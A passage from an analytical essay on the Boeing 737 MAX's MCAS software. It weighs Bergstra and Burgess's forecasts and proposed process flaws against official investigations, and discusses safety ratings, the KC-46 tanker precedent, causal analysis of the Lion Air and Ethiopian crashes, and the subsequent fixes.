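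The exception is that MCAS keeps working with one vane if the aircraft detects an electrical fault in the other. The FAA accepted this because a second, undetected failure on the same flight would be extremely improbable, and because it would cause only one MCAS command, which the pilots could overcome with the column alone. A bad reading from the remaining vane should therefore no longer be able to cause a crash.

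### What the fix implied about stalls

Bergstra and Burgess inferred from the shutdown that Boeing's engineers must have considered MCAS of little or no importance for preventing stalls. Vanes fail fairly often. A bird strike just after take-off can damage one, and Bergstra and Burgess say there had been hundreds of disagreements between vanes in recent years. After any such disagreement, the revised MCAS would stay off for the rest of the flight, which they argue the engineers would not have accepted if the MAX needed MCAS to avoid stalling.

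This argument has a gap, because after two crashes caused by false activations, Boeing might have been willing to give up a useful protection against stalls. The certification rules mostly close the gap. The FAA explains that a function an aircraft needs for safe flight and landing must still be available after any single failure. Boeing could therefore let one bad vane turn MCAS off only if the aircraft was safe without it. By announcing the fix, Boeing committed itself to that claim, which regulators could test.

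Boeing and the FAA ran many stall tests with MCAS and the Speed Trim System on and off. According to the FAA's August 2020 summary, the basic aircraft's stall characteristics met the rules either way. In its final rule, the FAA concluded from analysis, simulator sessions and flight tests that the MAX can continue to fly and land safely without MCAS. A pilot at a high angle of attack can still lower the nose by pushing the column forward. This is much better evidence than an inference from Boeing's fix, and it answers most of what the Joint Authorities Technical Review had asked about stalls. But it comes from the agency that approved the original aircraft, which published its conclusions without the test data.

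In its August summary, the FAA lists sections 25.201 and 25.203, both about stalls, among the rules that require more column force than the MAX would have without the Speed Trim System and MCAS. In a similar passage in the final rule, it names three other sections but neither of these. The FAA may be treating column force as separate from how the aircraft behaves in a stall, though it doesn't say so. Still, the August list means that the website Bergstra and Burgess quoted, which traced MCAS to section 25.203, had more support than KNKT's account suggests.

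They also asked how pilots could safely fly the new design for hours without MCAS if it was necessary, and why the plane had it if they could. The FAA answers that the rules are less demanding after a failure. A twin-engine airliner must meet every requirement with both engines running, but with one it only has to continue flying and land safely. Likewise, the MAX needs MCAS to meet the rules on column force when everything works, but only has to remain safe when MCAS fails.

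The inference was therefore sound about Boeing's view in 2019. It is weaker about what the engineers believed when they designed MCAS, since they may have settled the question only after the crashes. "No importance" would also be too strong, because a control column that gets heavier warns a pilot who is nearing a stall. A function that shapes handling therefore also helps to prevent stalls, although the aircraft doesn't depend on it to do so.

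### How the forecasts turned out

Bergstra and Burgess forecast how pilots, airlines and regulators would receive Boeing's plan. Some of their forecasts were conditional, so scoring them takes some judgement.

| Forecast in January 2020 | What happened by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots will need simulator training unless Boeing adds vanes | The FAA required simulator training in 2020 | Right, but partly old news |
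| Boeing is unlikely to carry out its plan as announced | The FAA approved the plan in 2020 with additions | Mostly wrong |
| Boeing may have to add a third vane | Boeing kept two vanes and added software checks | Wrong about the vane, right about the weakness |

They argued that pilots would need simulator training to practise flying with MCAS switched off, since one damaged vane could put them in that position. In September 2020 regulators from the US, Canada, Brazil and Europe tested the new procedures with airline pilots of varied experience, and concluded that MAX pilots needed special training on the ground and in a full flight simulator. But Boeing itself had recommended simulator training on 7 January 2020, ten days before the date on their paper, in which they still expected Boeing to argue against it. Their reason was also incomplete, because the training had to cover automatic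 trim and hand wheel techniques too.

They understood Boeing to be promising that regulators would certify the MAX within a reasonable time, under the same type rating as the NG, with new software and almost no new hardware. They rated it "implausible" that Boeing would keep this promise. Ten months later, after the fleet had been grounded for 20 months, the FAA approved the aircraft with two vanes and the same type rating. The doubts about Boeing's promise had some basis, since the FAA also required airlines to separate some of the stabilizer wiring, test every angle-of-attack sensor and make a test flight with each aircraft.

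**The third vane.** This was their most interesting forecast, and the model explains why they made it. With two vanes that disagree, the software can't tell which is wrong. With three, it can discard the odd one out, and MCAS becomes unavailable only if at least two are defective:

3f²(1 − f) + f³ = f²(3 − 2f)

In the example, this is about 3 in a million, compared with 20 in 10,000 for two vanes. They expected that this would persuade airlines and the public to demand a third vane, and that pilots would then need the hand wheel less often. They were wrong about the hand wheel because they thought a disagreement would leave pilots without electric trim. The FAA says that the electric trim switches keep working when the software shuts MCAS down. Pilots lose them only if they use the cutout switches.

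Families of the Ethiopian crash victims and the British Airline Pilots Association were among those who asked the FAA in 2020 to require a third vane, or a third value calculated from other data. The FAA refused, saying that the aircraft was safe without MCAS and so did not need MCAS to keep working after a vane failed. Turkey's aviation regulator and Ethiopian Airlines made the more modest proposal of combining existing signals to recognise a bad vane. On the Ethiopian flight, for example, the vane's heater failed at the moment the vane's reading jumped. The FAA replied that its regulations did not require such a check.

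According to Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX*, one regulator still asked for more reliable angle-of-attack data, but as a later improvement rather than a condition for the aircraft's return. Congress then required every MAX to have a "synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system" and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or the equivalent, according to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*. Boeing has to pay for these changes.

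Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes the upgrade, which keeps the two vanes and adds five software checks. For instance, a vane should swing briefly to a high value as the nose lifts at take-off, then settle near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. A vane hit by a bird may jump to a very high reading and lose its heater current. If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots' displays show which side has failed. Pilots also get a switch to silence the stick shaker, as Canada had insisted.

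These checks do much of what a third vane would do, because they can identify which vane is bad. The Lion Air vane, which read 21 degrees too high, should have failed the check for a reading near zero after take-off. Boeing says its engineers searched several million flight records from the NG and the MAX, and that the new checks would have caught every vane failure they found. This is encouraging, but Boeing ran the test itself, and future vanes may fail in ways those records don't contain.

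The FAA certified the MAX 10, the first model with the new system, on 20 October 2026. According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), newly certificated 737s must have the improvements from October 2027, and airlines must update their existing MAX aircraft by October 2029.

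## How well did the process flaws proposed from outside hold up?

Bergstra and Burgess forecast how Boeing's fix would fare and also named four flaws that might have occurred during MCAS's development. They called these candidates because they could not check whether any had occurred. Most of them can now be checked against the official reports.

| Candidate flaw | What Bergstra and Burgess suspected | Verdict |
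|---|---|---|
| Questionable safety classification | Nobody had a convincing scenario behind the "hazardous" rating | Right that the rating lacked support, but the rating that mattered was "major" |
| Too little use of earlier experience | Engineers ignored lessons from MCAS on the 767 tanker | Confirmed that the safeguards didn't carry over; the reason is unknown |
| Unfamiliar requirements | Nobody could state or test the requirement that the MAX feel like the NG | Contradicted for the software, partly confirmed for the aircraft |
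| Intervention overshoot | Too little research lay behind the size and length of MCAS's commands | Largely confirmed |

### The safety classification

Bergstra and Burgess believed that MCAS had software level B and reasoned by elimination about why. If MCAS protected the aircraft from stalling, losing it could be catastrophic, which would call for level A. If it only made the MAX handle like the NG, losing it could hardly be hazardous. The remaining explanation for level B was the hazard of MCAS activating when it shouldn't. They inferred that Boeing must have known its software could put pilots in a hazardous situation, and that "the cure is worse" than the problem. They concluded that the only acceptable level for MCAS was C or lower.

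The process of elimination led to the right failure, false activation of MCAS. Boeing rated the loss of MCAS "minor" and worried more about false activations. But it rated these "hazardous" only in the operational envelope. In normal flight, where both accidents began, it gave them the less severe rating of "major".

A "major" rating corresponds to level C, so in normal flight Boeing's MCAS already met the standard that Bergstra and Burgess proposed. But the rating rested on simulator tests that left out the alarms a bad vane sets off, and on doubtful assumptions about pilots. Bergstra and Burgess were therefore right to suspect missing scenarios, but insisting on level C would not have exposed these flaws.

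The rating also directly affected the design. In passages quoted by AirInsight (2019), KNKT says that Boeing discussed taking input from more than one vane and decided that a "major" rating didn't require it. KNKT thought a more severe rating should have ruled out the single vane. Boeing apparently based its decision on what the rating required rather than on which error was worse.

Comparing the ratings of the two failures isn't enough to judge whether MCAS was worth its risk, because that also depends on how often each could happen. A thrust reverser that deploys in flight can destroy an aircraft, as one did a Lauda Air 767 in 1991, while one that fails to deploy on landing is usually a small problem. Airliners have reversers anyway because manufacturers make in-flight deployment extremely rare.

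Boeing's safety requirements allowed the loss of MCAS, a "minor" failure, once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit for a "major" failure is once in 100,000 hours, which implies that a major failure is about 100 times as bad. For a rough estimate, suppose an aircraft needs MCAS in one hour out of 1,000, Boeing's figure for time spent outside the normal envelope, and that MCAS activates falsely once in 100,000 hours, the most that a "major" rating permits.

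| Event | Chance per hour | Relative harm | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS is needed but missing | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| False activation, if major | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.001 |
| False activation, if hazardous | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| False activation, if catastrophic | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

Even with Boeing's own rating, MCAS comes out as bad as the problem it was meant to fix. If a false activation can be catastrophic, it comes out 10,000 times worse. Regulators didn't design these limits to measure harm, so the exact figures mean little. But the assumptions favour MCAS, since an aircraft outside its normal envelope doesn't necessarily need it. The argument therefore still holds, at least for a version of MCAS that relied on one vane.

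### Experience from the tanker

The earlier version of MCAS is on the US Air Force's 767 tanker, the KC-46 Pegasus. Bergstra and Burgess thought that Boeing had probably reused the tanker's high-level requirements for the MAX without drawing enough on the experience behind them. They didn't compare the two designs, although the press had published the main differences in autumn 2019.

The table combines the Air Force's description, as reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, with what the Joint Authorities Technical Review found in the MAX's requirements.

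| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as certified |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack input | Compares two sensors | Uses one vane |
| Pilot pulls on the column | MCAS disengages | MCAS continues |
| Pilot interrupts a command | Pilot's inputs keep priority | MCAS can start again after five seconds |
| Speeds in the MCAS table | High | High, with low speeds added in flight testing |

Quartz's *Boeing's 737 Max MCAS has better designed military forerunner* quotes an Air Force procurement chief as saying that a tanker pilot who "grabs the stick" is completely in control. This description is probably incomplete, because MCAS is supposed to help while a pilot is pulling. Perhaps the tanker's version disengages only after a certain amount of force or movement.

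The tanker's engineers included these protections deliberately. In The Wall Street Journal's *Before 737 MAX, Boeing's Flight-Control System Included Key Safeguards*, a source explained the choice by saying, "You don't want the solution to be worse than the initial problem." Bergstra and Burgess reached nearly the same argument by elimination a few months later. At least one Boeing programme had therefore already considered this argument and changed its design because of it.

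Boeing told CNN (2019) that MCAS on the 737 MAX and MCAS on the tanker were "not directly comparable", because the aircraft differ in size, weight distribution and mission. The two aircraft also have MCAS for different reasons. According to aeroTELEGRAPH's *Before Boeing 737 Max*, the tanker carries extra tanks under its wings, which add lift and can push the nose up. Air & Space Forces Magazine instead says the tanker's balance shifts as it moves and unloads fuel. aeroTELEGRAPH also reports that the tanker has more advanced flight control computers, which make it easier to compare sensors.

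These differences explain why Boeing couldn't simply copy the tanker's software, but they didn't rule out the protections on the MAX. The revised MCAS compares both vanes and issues only commands that a pilot can overcome with the column.

Boeing also seems to have used its experience with the tanker selectively. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as "new or novel", partly because the tanker already had it. The panel thought the MAX's version should have counted as novel because it differed so much from the tanker's. Boeing therefore took reassurance from the earlier system but left out the features that made it safer. No published document establishes whether the MAX's engineers rejected those features or never considered them.

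### A MAX that feels like an NG

Bergstra and Burgess wrote the purpose of MCAS as a kind of equation:

737 NG ≡ 737 MAX without MCAS + X

Here ≡ means that pilots can't tell the two sides apart, and X is the software to be found. There might be many solutions or none. Bergstra and Burgess argued that computer science has no language for stating such a requirement precisely, and that different people might judge the result differently. The software engineers could not rely on an ordinary process such as DO-178 to produce X, so they should have refused the assignment.

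The programmers were almost certainly never asked to match the NG's type rating. Boeing added MCAS to meet the FAA's handling rules, and engineers can measure much of what those rules require, including how hard a pilot must pull as a turn tightens. By the time the requirements reached a programmer, they included a table of stabilizer movements. Boeing's public page *737 MAX Software Updates* defines MCAS as a way to improve handling and reduce the tendency to pitch up, without mentioning the NG. Bergstra and Burgess themselves doubted, in a note, that matching the type rating was a software engineer's job.

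The feel of an aircraft can also be tested. Manufacturers have test pilots fly an aircraft and rate its handling, and FAA guidance includes a method for doing this. Engineers can use this method even though it doesn't formally define feel.

The suspicion is more plausible for the aircraft as a whole. Boeing also wanted to spare NG pilots simulator training, so somebody had to judge whether all the differences together were small enough to allow that. In an issue paper, the FAA raised the concern that their cumulative effect might require more training. Boeing replied that its earlier projects set no precedent for considering this and that FAA guidance didn't require it. The FAA accepted the answer on 26 January 2016, about two months before Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds.

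The comparison also depended on who was flying. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that neither Boeing's test pilots nor the FAA's evaluation pilots were representative of airline pilots. Boeing assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the NG, and a promise that the MAX feels like an NG is of little use to a pilot who has never flown one. Some airlines, such as Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer of Ethiopian flight 302 had gone straight to the MAX.

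Bergstra and Burgess could have added that the equation also has to hold when something breaks. A vane that reads too high sets off confusing alarms on an NG, and on the original MAX it could also activate MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had reused, without formal validation, assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews would respond to a false angle of attack, and that MCAS had invalidated those assumptions. So the two aircraft could feel alike in normal flight but be very different to fly with a bad sensor.

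### Commands stronger than the research behind them

Finally, Bergstra and Burgess suspected that Boeing had not done enough research to justify having MCAS move the stabilizer so far and for so long. They argued that the stronger the command, the greater the danger when a false reading triggers it.

Boeing had flight-test evidence that MCAS needed a large stabilizer movement to help near a low-speed stall, but much less evidence about what that movement would do at the wrong time. For example, section 25.255 requires an aircraft to stay controllable when it is out of trim by the amount the trim system moves in three seconds. For the test, Boeing calculated that amount from the electric trim's rate of 0.2 degrees a second, although MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27.

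| Case | Nose-down movement |
|---|---|
| Boeing's test: three seconds at 0.2 degrees a second | 0.6 degrees |
| Three seconds at the MCAS rate | 0.81 degrees |
| Four seconds at the MCAS rate, the reaction time Boeing assumed | 1.08 degrees |
| One full low-speed MCAS command | 2.5 degrees |
| Two full commands | 5 degrees, more than the 4.2 available from level |

Boeing's test therefore covered about a quarter of one full low-speed command. KNKT adds that Boeing did no simulator test of a three-second malfunction at low speed. Boeing's engineers reasoned that MCAS couldn't reach its low-speed limit in three seconds, and that the high-speed tests covered the same movement. That reasoning holds only if pilots stop the movement in time, which was the assumption in doubt.

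This is the best supported of the four proposed flaws, but it concerns the size of a single MCAS command, and the total stabilizer movement over several commands mattered more. According to KNKT, pilots in Boeing's simulator sessions could counter a single malfunction with the elevators alone, even when MCAS ran past its limit before they responded. A single command of that size was probably survivable, but Boeing had far less evidence about the combined effect of repeated commands.

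### What was already public

The four candidate flaws concern what MCAS was for, where it came from and how strong it was. None covers the safety analysis missing after Boeing added the low-speed values, although the Joint Authorities Technical Review had reported the gap in October 2019.

Relying on the press doesn't excuse the omission. As the Anchorage Daily News noted that month, The Seattle Times had been first to report that Boeing raised the limit beyond the figure in its original safety assessment. A newspaper reader could have proposed that Boeing had failed to repeat its analysis after the change. It is surprising that Bergstra and Burgess didn't propose this, because they know software engineering well and checking the effects of a change is a basic part of it.

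It would also have been a better candidate than theirs because it specifies a step someone should have taken, a date after which they should have taken it, and a document that ought to exist. An investigator with access to the files can check all three. "Not enough research" and "not enough use of experience" are much harder to disprove, because someone first has to decide how much is enough.

By the end of October 2019, they could also have listed Boeing's reliance on pilots to handle false MCAS activations and the assumptions about pilots that the NTSB had questioned.

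### Turning a candidate into an established flaw

Bergstra and Burgess suggest interviewing the software engineers, if they are willing to cooperate, which would be the simplest method. So far, however, most of the evidence has come from documents. Hazard assessments and successive versions of the requirements were enough to establish that the safety analysis was missing, without public testimony from any programmer. Finding out whether anyone working on the MAX looked at the tanker's protections would require minutes of a design review or a witness.

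If nobody can confirm a flaw directly, Bergstra and Burgess would instead use their court procedure, in which the court multiplies its starting odds by a likelihood ratio. The starting odds must not be zero, because then no evidence could change them. The expert must set the ratio before the witness testifies, so that the testimony can't influence it. The ratio goes on the record, but the court keeps its starting odds and its threshold for a decision private. Bergstra and Burgess took DNA cases as their precedent.

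In an invented example, a witness confirms that Boeing's files contain no comparison of MCAS on the MAX with MCAS on the tanker. An expert has estimated that such a comparison would be missing from 80 per cent of projects that neglected earlier experience and 20 per cent of those that used it properly. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 20 = 4.

| Court's private starting odds | Odds after the evidence | Probability of the flaw |
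|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 1 to 3 | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

If the flaw only has to be more likely than not, a court that starts with odds of 1 to 9 rejects it, and the other two accept it. All three heard the same expert, and the parties can't see why the results differ. Juries don't explain their verdicts either, but a judge normally has to give reasons, and an appeal court can't review starting odds it never sees.

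The 80 and 20 per cent figures are a bigger problem. DNA experts can use population samples to estimate how common a genetic profile is, but nobody has a comparable collection of software projects with known flaws, and companies have little reason to supply one. An expert's ratio would therefore be a professional opinion.

Courts could also count the same evidence twice, because many official findings about MCAS rest on the same Boeing documents. Suppose a court starts at odds of 1 to 3 and gives each of two such findings a likelihood ratio of 4. If it treats them as independent, it would multiply its odds by 16 and end at 84 per cent, instead of the 57 per cent it would reach by counting the shared evidence once.

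Proving that a flaw occurred doesn't prove that anyone was at fault. Bergstra and Burgess apply Bryan Choi's argument about software as a profession to their own list of flaws. If a survey found that most software projects contain such flaws, a court would have reason to start with high odds that one occurred, but it might be unrealistic to say that competent engineers should have avoided it.

### Showing a better design instead

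Claimants can also base their arguments on the aircraft rather than the process. According to Bergstra and Burgess, *Technological Solutions to Human Error and How They Can Kill You*, by the law professor W. Bradley Wendel (2019), advises lawyers who suspect a design defect to present an alternative that would have avoided the problem. Many US courts expect this in product liability cases. The alternative is usually called a "reasonable alternative design", meaning a feasible change that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. Bergstra and Burgess call it a "rational" alternative design.

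They distrust alternatives from outsiders. They argue that flight control systems have so many interdependent parts that nobody can trust a proposed change without testing it, and that a manufacturer's lawyers could easily dismiss the proposal as naive. An alternative must also do more than prevent the two crashes. Deleting MCAS would have prevented them, but the MAX would then have failed the handling rules. Boeing's own alternative deserves more trust because Boeing's engineers know the whole aircraft.

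Bergstra and Burgess's paper contains good examples of the danger. They imagine a version of MCAS that switches itself off after two interventions. This would probably have saved Lion Air flight 610, whose captain trimmed back the early commands. But two full commands are enough to move the stabilizer to its nose-down stop if nobody corrects them. They also imagine software that learns to notice sudden changes in one angle-of-attack vane. It might have caught the fault on the Ethiopian flight, where the vane's reading jumped after take-off, but the Lion Air vane was wrong from the start. They don't claim that either idea would have worked.

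Their objection is weaker when the alternative comes from the manufacturer. Boeing's revised MCAS is the obvious example, but US federal rules of evidence generally bar claimants from using a later repair to prove that the original design was defective. Claimants can use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the manufacturer disputes that. Bergstra and Burgess also think it would be unfair to hold the fix against Boeing, because outsiders can't tell how hard it was to develop.

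The tanker avoids both difficulties because Boeing designed its protections before the crashes. A claimant could point to that design and would only need to show that comparing two sensors was practical on a 737. Boeing could reply that the tanker's computers made this easier. Experts could then debate cost and engineering without guessing what happened in a meeting in 2012.

For someone seeking compensation, pointing to an alternative design is therefore usually more practical, because it doesn't require an engineer's admission or a likelihood ratio that nobody knows how to calculate. But it doesn't show which step in Boeing's process failed, which engineers need to know to prevent the next accident.

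## Which process flaws bear on the accidents, and which do not?

Anyone who looks closely at a large aircraft manufacturer will find process flaws, most of them unrelated to any particular crash. After 2018, reporters and investigators found many at Boeing and its suppliers. Some help explain the crashes, while others are at most a sign of careless work.

Bergstra and Burgess give a hypothetical example in a note to their second paper. If tests covered too little of the code that unfolds the landing gear, that would be a process flaw, but it "cannot possibly have any relation to the two accidents". Few real cases are as clear as this one.

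### Path, product and crash

Three questions are enough to sort most process flaws. Could the flawed part have affected the stabilizer command, the sensor data or what the crew saw? Would the aircraft or its manuals have been different if people had done the process step properly? Would that difference have made the accidents less likely?

No causal path connects the landing gear software to the accidents. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain called for the gear to come up in the same second that the stick shaker started, according to the cockpit transcript published by the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau. The timing was a coincidence, because the stick shaker was responding to the left angle-of-attack vane, which plays no part in raising the wheels.

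A process flaw in the autopilot or autothrottle software could bear on the Ethiopian Airlines accident even if it had no connection to MCAS. BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, which contains the French accident investigators' comments on the crash, describes what the false reading did before MCAS activated. It raised the minimum speed calculated for the left side above 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed. When the captain managed to engage the autopilot, the autopilot lowered the nose to reach that speed, and the stabilizer moved from 5.6 to 4.6 units. The false reading also kept the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, from leaving its take-off setting, so the engines stayed at take-off thrust. The rising speed made the aircraft harder to trim.

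The hardest question is often whether a process flaw affected the product, because someone has to decide what doing the step properly would have involved. Boeing did not repeat its safety analysis after adding the low-speed values to MCAS. Suppose a new analysis had kept the assumption that pilots react within four seconds, and so had produced the same "major" rating. Suppose also that a better assumption alone would have changed nothing, because the old analysis covered only the weaker MCAS. Then correcting either flaw alone would have left the aircraft as it was, but correcting both might have prevented the crashes, so an investigator who considered the flaws one at a time could wrongly dismiss both.

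| Flaw | Path | Product if done properly | Effect on the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin testing of the landing gear software (hypothetical) | None | Perhaps better landing gear software | None |
| Thin testing of the MCAS code (hypothetical) | To the stabilizer command | Probably the same, since the code seems to have met its requirements | Probably none |
| No safety analysis of low-speed MCAS | To the stabilizer command | Probably different, for example with a limit on total movement | Both much less likely |
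| No test of the AOA DISAGREE alert without the indicator | To what pilots and mechanics saw | A working alert | Lion Air somewhat less likely, Ethiopian hardly affected |

### Working backwards from the crash

Peter Ladkin, who defended the MAX's programmers, developed Why-Because Analysis, a method for tracing the causes of accidents. The analyst starts with the accident and asks which events and conditions were necessary for it, then asks the same about each of those. The result is a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

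To decide whether A was a cause of B, the analyst asks whether B would still have happened without A if everything else had stayed as close as possible to what actually occurred. Ladkin took this idea from the philosopher David Lewis. The analyst also checks that the causes listed for each event are together enough to bring it about. If they aren't, a cause is missing.

In outline, Lion Air flight 610 dived into the sea because MCAS had moved the stabilizer almost to its nose-down stop and the first officer had trimmed back too little. MCAS kept issuing commands because it used one vane, that vane read 21 degrees too high, and nothing limited the number of commands. The vane read too high because, the day before, an engineer had replaced a failed sensor with a badly calibrated one.

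*Boeing 737 MAX – Still Not Fixed*, a critic's paper on the US Senate commerce committee's website, collects the evidence on that original sensor. In December 2018, investigators found that one of its two resolvers, which measure the vane's angle, worked only above about 60°C. Further tests in June 2019 revealed a broken wire in the resolver's coil. Epoxy had stuck a loose loop of the wire between two insulators that expand by different amounts when heated.

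By Ladkin's standard, this manufacturing defect was a cause of the Lion Air crash, because if the original sensor had kept working, nobody would have replaced it with the one that activated MCAS. An outsider would be unlikely to think of a stray loop of wire in a part that was no longer on the aircraft when it crashed. Someone working backwards from the accident reaches the defect in a few steps, but doesn't reach the landing gear software.

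The crash question is less strict than a Why-Because graph. The missing AOA DISAGREE alert counts under the crash question because a working alert would have made a mechanic more likely to check the sensor. It would probably not count as a cause in a Why-Because graph, because nobody can say that a working alert would have prevented the crash. KNKT's definition of a contributing factor is closer to the crash question, since it requires only that removing the factor would have lowered the likelihood or severity of the accident.

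Neither approach ranks causes by importance. The broken wire was necessary for the Lion Air crash, but sensors fail for many reasons, and fixing one kind of defect would not have protected the MAX from the others. MCAS's reliance on a single vane was necessary for both crashes and would have remained dangerous on every MAX in service.

### A flaw as evidence of other flaws

A flaw that had no effect on the accidents can still be evidence about how people worked. If a team tested the landing gear software badly, it may have tested other software badly too.

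Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose one team in five has a weak process. If the process is weak, the chance that any given component has low test coverage is 50 per cent. If the process is sound, it is 5 per cent. Before anyone looks, the chance that MCAS has low coverage is:

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

Now an auditor finds low coverage in the landing gear software, and the same team wrote MCAS. The chance that the team's process is weak rises from 20 per cent to:

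(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ 0.14 = 0.71

The chance that MCAS also has low coverage is then:

0.71 × 0.5 + 0.29 × 0.05 = 0.37

The landing gear software had no effect on either flight, so it did not cause the accidents. The finding is still evidence, because it has raised the chance from 14 to about 37 per cent. "Cannot possibly have any relation" is therefore too strong.

The increase depends on who did the work and on how the auditor chose what to look at.

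| What an outsider learns | Chance that MCAS has low coverage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% |
| The landing gear software has low coverage, and the same team wrote MCAS | 37% |
| The same, but with only an even chance that one team wrote both | 26% |
| The same, but unrelated teams wrote them | 14% |
| At least one of the team's 20 components has low coverage | 18% |

In the last row, a sound team with 20 components has a 64 per cent chance of having at least one with low coverage, so a news report of one such component is weak evidence about the team. Reporters also don't choose components at random, since they are more likely to write about software that was tested badly.

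The AOA DISAGREE alert is a real case of this kind. Collins supplied the software for both the displays and the flight control computer, so its mistake with the alert is some evidence about its work on MCAS. But the two pieces of software may have had little in common beyond the company. *Re-Submittal of Deliverable 2, Certification Plan 23168* (Pasztor, 2019) and Pasztor's other letters to the FAA on Boeing's behalf show that in 2019 Boeing submitted the new display and flight control software under separate certification plans. Each plan had its own document describing how the developers would meet the software standard.

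Even strong evidence that Boeing tested MCAS too little would not have explained the crashes, because code that implements a wrong requirement passes tests written from that requirement. Evidence about how Boeing set requirements is more useful. The computer fault that FAA pilots tested in June 2019 caused neither crash, but Boeing had rated both that fault and an MCAS malfunction "major" because it expected crews to cope. This is good evidence that Boeing habitually overestimated how well pilots would cope, rather than making the mistake in only one document.

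### The low-paid programmers

In June 2019, Bloomberg reported that Boeing and its subcontractors had used temporary workers earning as little as $9 an hour to develop and test software, many of them employed by Indian companies. ThePrint republished the story as *Boeing engineers blame cheap Indian software for 737 Max problems*.

The main source on the quality of the code was Mark Rabin, the former Boeing software engineer, who had worked in a flight-test group that supported the MAX. He described recent graduates employed by HCL Technologies, an Indian company, working at desks near Boeing Field in Seattle. They usually worked to Boeing's specifications, and he said their code often went back and forth many times because it was wrong. HCL engineers' online résumés listed work on developing and testing the MAX's display software. Employees of Cyient, another Indian company, had worked on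 software for flight-test equipment.

Boeing replied that it had not relied on either company for MCAS or for the faulty cockpit alert. HCL said it had no connection with the MAX's continuing problems.

Even if Boeing's denial is wrong, the use of contractors doesn't explain the flaws in MCAS. All the evidence suggests that the code did what Boeing had asked, and an experienced programmer paid $40 an hour would have received the same requirements. The story also doesn't identify any contractor who worked on MCAS. Rabin lost his job in 2015, before Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. ThePrint's headline goes further than the engineers in the story, who don't say that Indian programmers caused the crashes.

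The display software is a harder case because it could affect what the crew saw. According to the story, Rockwell Collins won the contract for the MAX's displays and relied partly on HCL engineers in India, Iowa and the Seattle area. Collins had used HCL to test software since 2000, and by 2010 more than 400 HCL employees worked for it at two Indian centres. Collins made the change that disabled the AOA DISAGREE alert, so an HCL employee could in principle have written or tested it. No published account reports this, and Boeing denies it. Boeing's own engineers also tested and accepted the change, so cheap labour at a supplier would at best be part of the explanation.

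The Cyient work is very unlikely to have contributed to the accidents, since airliners don't carry flight-test equipment in service. The only conceivable connection is that bad flight-test data might have led Boeing to give MCAS the wrong strength, and nobody has suggested that this happened.

The article's better argument has little to do with India. Rick Ludtke, a flight controls engineer whom Boeing laid off in 2017, said that cost-cutting had gradually eroded the skills of Boeing's Seattle-area designers. Rabin recalled a manager telling a room of mostly senior engineers that Boeing didn't need them because its products were mature. Peter Lemme, the former Boeing flight-controls engineer, called the MAX a "backwater" for ambitious engineers. If Boeing lacked experienced people to write requirements and assess hazards, the shortage could have affected MCAS directly.

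Boeing might not have designed MCAS differently even if it had kept more of its experienced engineers. Lemme thought that many people should have asked about a failed sensor. At least two Boeing engineers did ask, and colleagues reassured them. More experience might have helped those colleagues, but it wouldn't have corrected an assumption about pilots that the whole industry shared. Ludtke and Rabin knew Boeing from the inside, but they also had reason to resent it. The loss of experience is a plausible background cause, but the claim is too vague to test without knowing who left which team.

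### The documentation audit

In early November 2019, officials from the FAA and its European counterpart visited Collins in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to check its development records for the revised MAX software. Shepardson and Frost (2019) reported for Reuters that the officials found problems and could not finish the check. A person briefed on the visit said the paperwork had gaps and was substandard. Boeing said the paperwork was complete and in the same format as earlier submissions, and that the regulators had asked for a different format.

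Levin (2019) reported in Bloomberg's *Audit of Boeing's 737 Max fixes could keep the plane grounded longer* that the officials had rejected an audit by Boeing, and quoted the European agency's director as saying there was "still some work to be done". Boeing needed full audit results before the final simulator tests. Shepardson (2020) reported in *U.S., European regulators to meet with Boeing this week* that the regulators were still trying to complete the audit in January.

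Pasztor's letters show part of the work that followed. Rockwell Collins's plan for the flight control computer's software went to the FAA on 25 October. Boeing sent revised versions on 23 November, 4 December and 20 December, the last with a spreadsheet answering both regulators' comments.

The audit's findings do not bear on the accidents, because neither aircraft had the audited software. On 27 February 2019, Boeing asked the FAA to hurry its review of the stabilizer safety analysis so that it could flight-test a version of the fix on 7 March, less than a week before the Ethiopian crash. Officials audited a later version in November.

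The audit is weak evidence about how Collins developed the original MCAS. Shepardson and Frost's sources saw no sign that the software needed changing, and a person familiar with such audits said that inconsistencies and omissions are common and rarely lead to changes. If audits found gaps in 90 per cent of weak processes and 60 per cent of sound ones, finding gaps would raise a 20 per cent chance that a process was weak to only 27 per cent. Boeing and Collins were also rewriting the software under pressure to get the fleet flying, which could have made their records worse than usual.

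Boeing's defence, that its paperwork followed the format of past submissions, is more revealing than the gaps in that paperwork. If it is true, the regulators may have accepted similar paperwork for the original software, or never looked at it as closely. That would reflect on the FAA's oversight as much as on Boeing. The gaps also don't show that the underlying work was bad, since a team can test well and write up the tests badly.

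### Why the Ethiopian vane failed

Investigators agree that the left vane's reading on flight 302 was false, but disagree about the cause. According to NTSB (2023), the Ethiopian bureau concluded that electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture made the sensor's heater fail, which caused the false reading. The NTSB and BEA think that an object, most likely a bird, hit the vane and broke it off.

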